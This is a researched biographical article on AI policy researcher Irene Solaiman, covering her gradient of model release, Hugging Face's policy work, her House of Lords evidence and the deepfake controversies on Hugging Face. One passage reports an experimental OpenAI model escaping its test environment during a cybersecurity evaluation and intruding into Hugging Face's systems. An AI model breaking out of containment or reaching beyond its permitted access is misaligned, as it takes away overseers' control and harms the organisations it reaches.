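The chip costs leave out servers and electricity, and a compressed version of Llama would need only about $200,000 of chips. Even so, the figures support the argument. A user could buy roughly 230 billion tokens of output through DeepSeek v3's API for the price of the chips that run it. Most people would therefore use this open model through somebody else's servers, much as they use a closed one. The language counts are less reliable, because they come from developers' own documents and are weak evidence of how well a model writes in each language. All four models are old now, and prices change quickly.

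According to Hugging Face, the mean size of a downloaded open model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users download very large models, while the typical download is still small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

Two models can both count as downloadable on the 2023 scale even though a student can run one and only a well-funded laboratory can run the other. A closed chatbot can reach far more people, including attackers, than either of them. Solaiman now treats release as a starting condition rather than the main measure of who can use or misuse a system. In her talk, she also admitted that in 2023 she had not thought through how widely people would build small open models into other products.

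But Solaiman and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. The provider of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. As they acknowledge, developers also can't monitor models that run locally. The cost barrier tends to fall too. By early 2025, smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer. An open model that is too expensive to misuse this year may be cheap to run in a few years, and its developer won't be able to withdraw it.

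### Objections, and the scale in 2026

Critics often object that no single scale can describe a system's openness, because a developer can open some parts and close others. By 2024, researchers were judging the openness of each part separately, and the Open Source Initiative had published a definition of open source AI. Solaiman had conceded in 2023 that her scale could not capture every component. Other critics argued that an open model is of little use to people who can't pay to run it, and *Beyond Release* largely adopts this argument.

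*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which Solaiman co-wrote, examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Models whose developers disclosed their training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. In 2025, downloads of models with open weights alone exceeded downloads of models that met the formal definition of open source for the first time. On Solaiman's scale, use has shifted from the fully open level to the downloadable one, and outsiders have lost one of the main means of auditing that openness was supposed to give them.

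The same study offers a partial test of her claim that openness spreads power. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, and their share has since fallen sharply. Unaffiliated developers and online communities gained share first, followed by Chinese companies. Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may now be concentrating the market again. These figures cover only downloads of open models, so they can't show whether openness has taken power from the companies that sell closed ones.

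A security incident in 2026 involved models at several levels of the scale. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion and tried to analyse the logs with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

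GLM-5.2 is downloadable on the 2023 scale and, as the scale would predict, its user had full control and no outside safeguards. The other models fit less well. OpenAI's experimental model was fully closed but still affected an outside company. The scale only measures who can use a model, so it leaves out what the model itself can reach, which matters much more for systems that act on their own than it did for the text and image generators of 2022. The commercial models were at the API level, but being a paying customer did not determine what Hugging Face could do with them. The 2025 paper handles that case better because it treats the limits on a particular user as part of access.

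OpenMined goes further, arguing that the whole debate wrongly assumes that more openness must mean less control. It wants technology that lets each contributor of data or models set conditions on every use. With it, Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems, and a provider could have made a narrow exception. This challenges the trade-off at the centre of the 2023 paper, but OpenMined is promoting its own method, which it is still testing. Solaiman's co-author Trask is also from OpenMined.

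The fully open level has held up best. The American research institute Ai2 publishes training data as well as weights, so its models belong there. Even fully open releases need someone to pay for hosting. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the site's standard limits on Ai2's traffic, so that people could download even its largest datasets at full speed.

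## Leading public policy at Hugging Face and public recognition (2022 to 2026)

Alongside her research, Solaiman has represented Hugging Face to governments. The company benefits from rules that make it easy to share models, so it has a stake in the questions she studies.

### Her titles and the policy team

Solaiman joined Hugging Face in April 2022. Early on, Women in AI Ethics and the FWD50 conference introduced her as policy director, and in 2023 MIT Technology Review called her global public policy director. By 8 November 2023, she was introducing herself as head of global policy. Some profiles date this title to April 2022, but she was probably a director then.

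Reference works list Solaiman as chief policy officer since 2025. In May 2026, her own Hugging Face profile showed her as a member of the company and its policy team but gave no title. The profile suggests she still worked there that spring, but it doesn't confirm the promotion or show what post she holds in December.

Siili credits her with building the company's policy framework from scratch. Hugging Face describes policy as work shared across the company. Researchers, lawyers and engineers do it alongside their other work, on subjects such as healthcare, art and evaluation, and no separate communications or global affairs department is in charge. As a result, people who comment on a proposed rule about testing may have run such tests themselves, but it is also hard to tell who wrote what.

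Hugging Face's list of its policy materials has 36 entries from June 2022 to March 2026, of which 22 are for the United States, 10 for the European Union and 4 for the United Kingdom. The company names an individual in only four of them. Three are for addresses to Congress in 2023, two by its chief executive, Clément Delangue, and one by its chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell. The fourth is for Solaiman's evidence to the House of Lords.

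### What Hugging Face asked governments for

Solaiman put her name to at least two of Hugging Face's early responses to the US government. Her profile lists the posts summarising them among her articles. The first response, the *AI Policy @🤗* comments of June 2022, concerned a planned national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The company supported the plan and asked the government to appoint technical and ethical experts as advisers. It wanted priority given to technical experts with a record of ethical innovation, who could tell officials what was technically feasible.

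The second response went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, which had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗* summary of June 2023 makes three recommendations:

- Look at every stage of development. If assessors only examine the finished system, developers may comply on the surface and leave deeper problems alone until they cause serious harm.
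- Combine internal requirements, such as good documentation, with access for outsiders, who need it to check whether a developer's claims are true.
- Involve as many kinds of people as possible, including journalists, advocacy groups and researchers from several disciplines, because no single organisation can understand all the effects.

The summary doesn't propose a regulator or a penalty for breaking these principles. They also suit Hugging Face, which already documented its large collaborative projects in public, while a company selling a closed model would have to reveal much more.

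The subjects of Hugging Face's policy submissions changed with the political agenda. In 2024, the company commented on US plans for open-weight models and for reporting requirements on advanced models. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it sent four sets of comments on successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its most recent US submissions are mostly about using AI in science, though in February 2026 it also answered a request about the security of AI agents, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

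Hugging Face also changed how it described itself to the U.S. government. In its submission on open-weight models, it said it was "based in the U.S. and France" (Hugging Face, 2024). A year later, in its advice on the new administration's AI Action Plan, it called itself a "community-driven U.S. company" (Hugging Face, 2025). It probably changed the wording because the new administration cared more about American leadership in AI.

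### Evidence to the House of Lords

Solaiman appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models, with three other witnesses from industry and academia. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) mistakenly describes her as "formerly of DeepMind" rather than OpenAI.

The committee wanted to know whether regulators had to choose between open and closed models. Solaiman told it that there was no agreed definition of open source for language models, and offered her release gradient as an alternative. She emphasized disclosure most. Developers rarely publish how they decided to release a model, so outsiders can't see which risks they considered. She praised the spread of model cards, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran. Developers had adopted them without any law requiring it.

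She acknowledged that nobody sets what a model card must contain. Reuel and colleagues later found that developers' reports covered social impact only thinly.

Two of the other witnesses gave reasons to doubt that openness is enough. John McDermid, a professor of safety engineering at the University of York, said that he would learn nothing from looking at two billion numbers inside a model, and that regulators should first work out what information they need. Outsiders can also find a fault in an open system that nobody has the duty or the money to repair. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the auditing company Holistic AI, described facial recognition software that anyone can download. Researchers had documented its race, gender and age biases, but nobody had fixed them and people were still using the software.

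Baroness Harding, being deliberately provocative, asked whether the arguments on both sides were just commercial self-interest. Solaiman replied that she was speaking from industry and that regulators should treat industry with some scepticism. She added that researchers feared being unable to study the social effects of language models. A researcher may lack the computing power to run an open model, and sending questions to a closed one may not be enough to study its biases. She was already distinguishing openness from access, more than a year before *Beyond Release*.

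Lord Hall asked whether some models should have to pass safety tests before release, and by what criteria. Solaiman called assessments before release necessary, but she didn't say which models a law should cover or what score should stop a release. She explained that testing has to continue afterwards because nobody can fully measure some effects, such as a language model's effect on jobs, until businesses have used it for some time. Even a popular test may reveal little. WinoBias measures gender bias as a number but treats gender as binary, and its result may not hold for a particular use of the model. Solaiman called toxicity a "very fuzzy term" when Koshiyama listed it among the things to test. She had used toxicity scores herself in the PALMS study, with warnings about their flaws.

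She wanted the testing to involve outside auditors, more expertise within government, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. She cited an event at the DEF CON hacker conference that August, where organisers had trained community college students in red-teaming. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai warned that only a few companies could afford to pass the tests if they became too onerous, a concern that mattered to open developers.

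The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how testing before release could work if other people then fine-tune an open model. Solaiman answered that Hugging Face can take weights down from its platform and that developers publish their early evaluations with the model. Neither measure solves the problem, because removing a model from one site doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and tests on the original can't show what someone will later train it to do.

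### Her views in interviews

In her Siili interview, which was online by November 2024, Solaiman said working on early GPT systems taught her that nobody can write meaningful policy or build robust safety measures without knowing what a system can and can't do.

Solaiman used the example of a model that estimates house prices to explain why general-purpose AI systems are harder to judge. An evaluator can check whether that model treats neighbourhoods and groups of people equally. A text generator has no single purpose, so there is no fixed standard of fairness to judge it by. Its developers have to ask whether its output is harmful, to whom, and how the harm differs between cultures.

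Solaiman called it lazy and "potentially dangerous" to train models on whatever data a developer can scrape from the internet. She prefers datasets that are curated for a particular application and comply with the law. That standard is practical for a model that estimates home prices but hard to meet for general language models, since even GPT-2 was trained on far more web pages than a small team could check by hand.

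She thought the EU had emphasised trustworthy AI in its approach to regulation, while the United States had emphasised innovation and cooperation with private companies. She worried that differing state laws in America would confuse companies. Because AI systems cross borders, she wanted countries to work together, and cited the OECD's AI principles and a US-UK partnership on AI safety as examples. She was hopeful about smaller local models and about cheaper text and speech tools for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

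She also said that content made without a person's consent, sexual or otherwise, was a growing problem, and that it was essential to hold users accountable when they clearly intend harm. Two years later, critics were asking how much of that responsibility belonged to Hugging Face.

### Sexual deepfakes and the case against open hosting

In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved image generators to Hugging Face from another site, Civitai, which had banned them under pressure from payment processors. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* covered models of teenage celebrities. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed only some of the models.

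The European nonprofit AI Forensics then examined Spaces, the part of the site where people run models in their web browser. It tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026, giving each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request for a topless version. Seven produced one. AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, these Spaces received 1,081 submissions within a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.

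The percentages may overstate how common such use is, because they count requests, not people, and a user who got no picture may have tried again. But the test of the nine Spaces doesn't depend on the percentages, and it needed no technical skill.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue two days after AI Forensics published its findings. She cited a further review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced and none checked the requests or the pictures that users uploaded (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan asked how Hugging Face reviewed tools before they went public, how many it had since removed, and how a victim could report one. She requested answers by 20 August and did not mention Solaiman in the letter.

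Hugging Face's policies prohibit sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. In statements also quoted in Hassan's letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but maintained that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. An early version of WIRED's article says the company did not respond to questions, so the magazine probably added these statements later. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply to Hassan's questions.

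Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher at AI Forensics, told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes into and comes out of a system. Neither side's claim is fully convincing. Spaces run many kinds of software from thousands of developers, so a single filter for all of them would be hard to build. But Hugging Face could require one for popular image editors, a much smaller group. The usual defence of open models, that nobody can monitor a copy on someone else's computer, doesn't apply to a tool that people use through the company's own site. In her 2023 paper, Solaiman includes filters among the safeguards that work best when a provider controls access in this way.

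Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that the French government's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. In December 2026, the Commission announced that an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps had begun to apply. Most of the tools that AI Forensics tested were presented as general image editors, so the ban's effect depends largely on whether it covers them.

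A broader objection is that the most capable open models could carry out cyberattacks. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that people in the field put open models three to six months behind the closed ones that broke into Hugging Face. Safety advocates fear worse attacks once open models catch up, since nobody can reliably recall open models or keep their safeguards in place. Dozens of companies responded by forming an alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open tools for cyber defence. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models.

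Nvidia then agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so Solaiman's advice to the Lords to treat industry with scepticism will apply even more to Hugging Face's policy work after the sale.

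### Awards, profiles and advisory roles

MIT Technology Review named Solaiman one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2023, in the AI and robotics category, mainly for her work on releasing GPT-2 in phases. The magazine said that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were using this approach for ChatGPT, the new Bing search and LLaMA, but gave no evidence that any of them had adopted it from her. It also recognised her continuing work on releasing AI systems and on considering a community's values before a system reaches it. She told the magazine that she wanted AI to work for people who never use it but "likely will be affected" by it.

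In early 2024, TechCrunch interviewed Solaiman for a series on women in AI whose work often goes unrecognised. Harvard FAS Career Services' *The women in AI making a difference* (2024) listed her among five people to know from the series, along with the European Parliament member Eva Maydell and the lawyer Rashida Richardson. She said she was proudest of her work on release, according to daily.dev's summary of the interview.

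Her advisory roles are less well documented. According to a December 2023 biography from a Singapore government conference, she was on the policy steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, and on the advisory committee of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. The biography also lists her as having advised responsible AI projects at the OECD and at IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Aspen Digital's biography lists all four roles in almost the same words, so the two probably share a source. Neither describes what she did in these roles.

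The same biographies say she "led public policy" at OpenAI. Clark was the company's policy director when she arrived, and MIT Technology Review gives her title at OpenAI as researcher and public policy manager.
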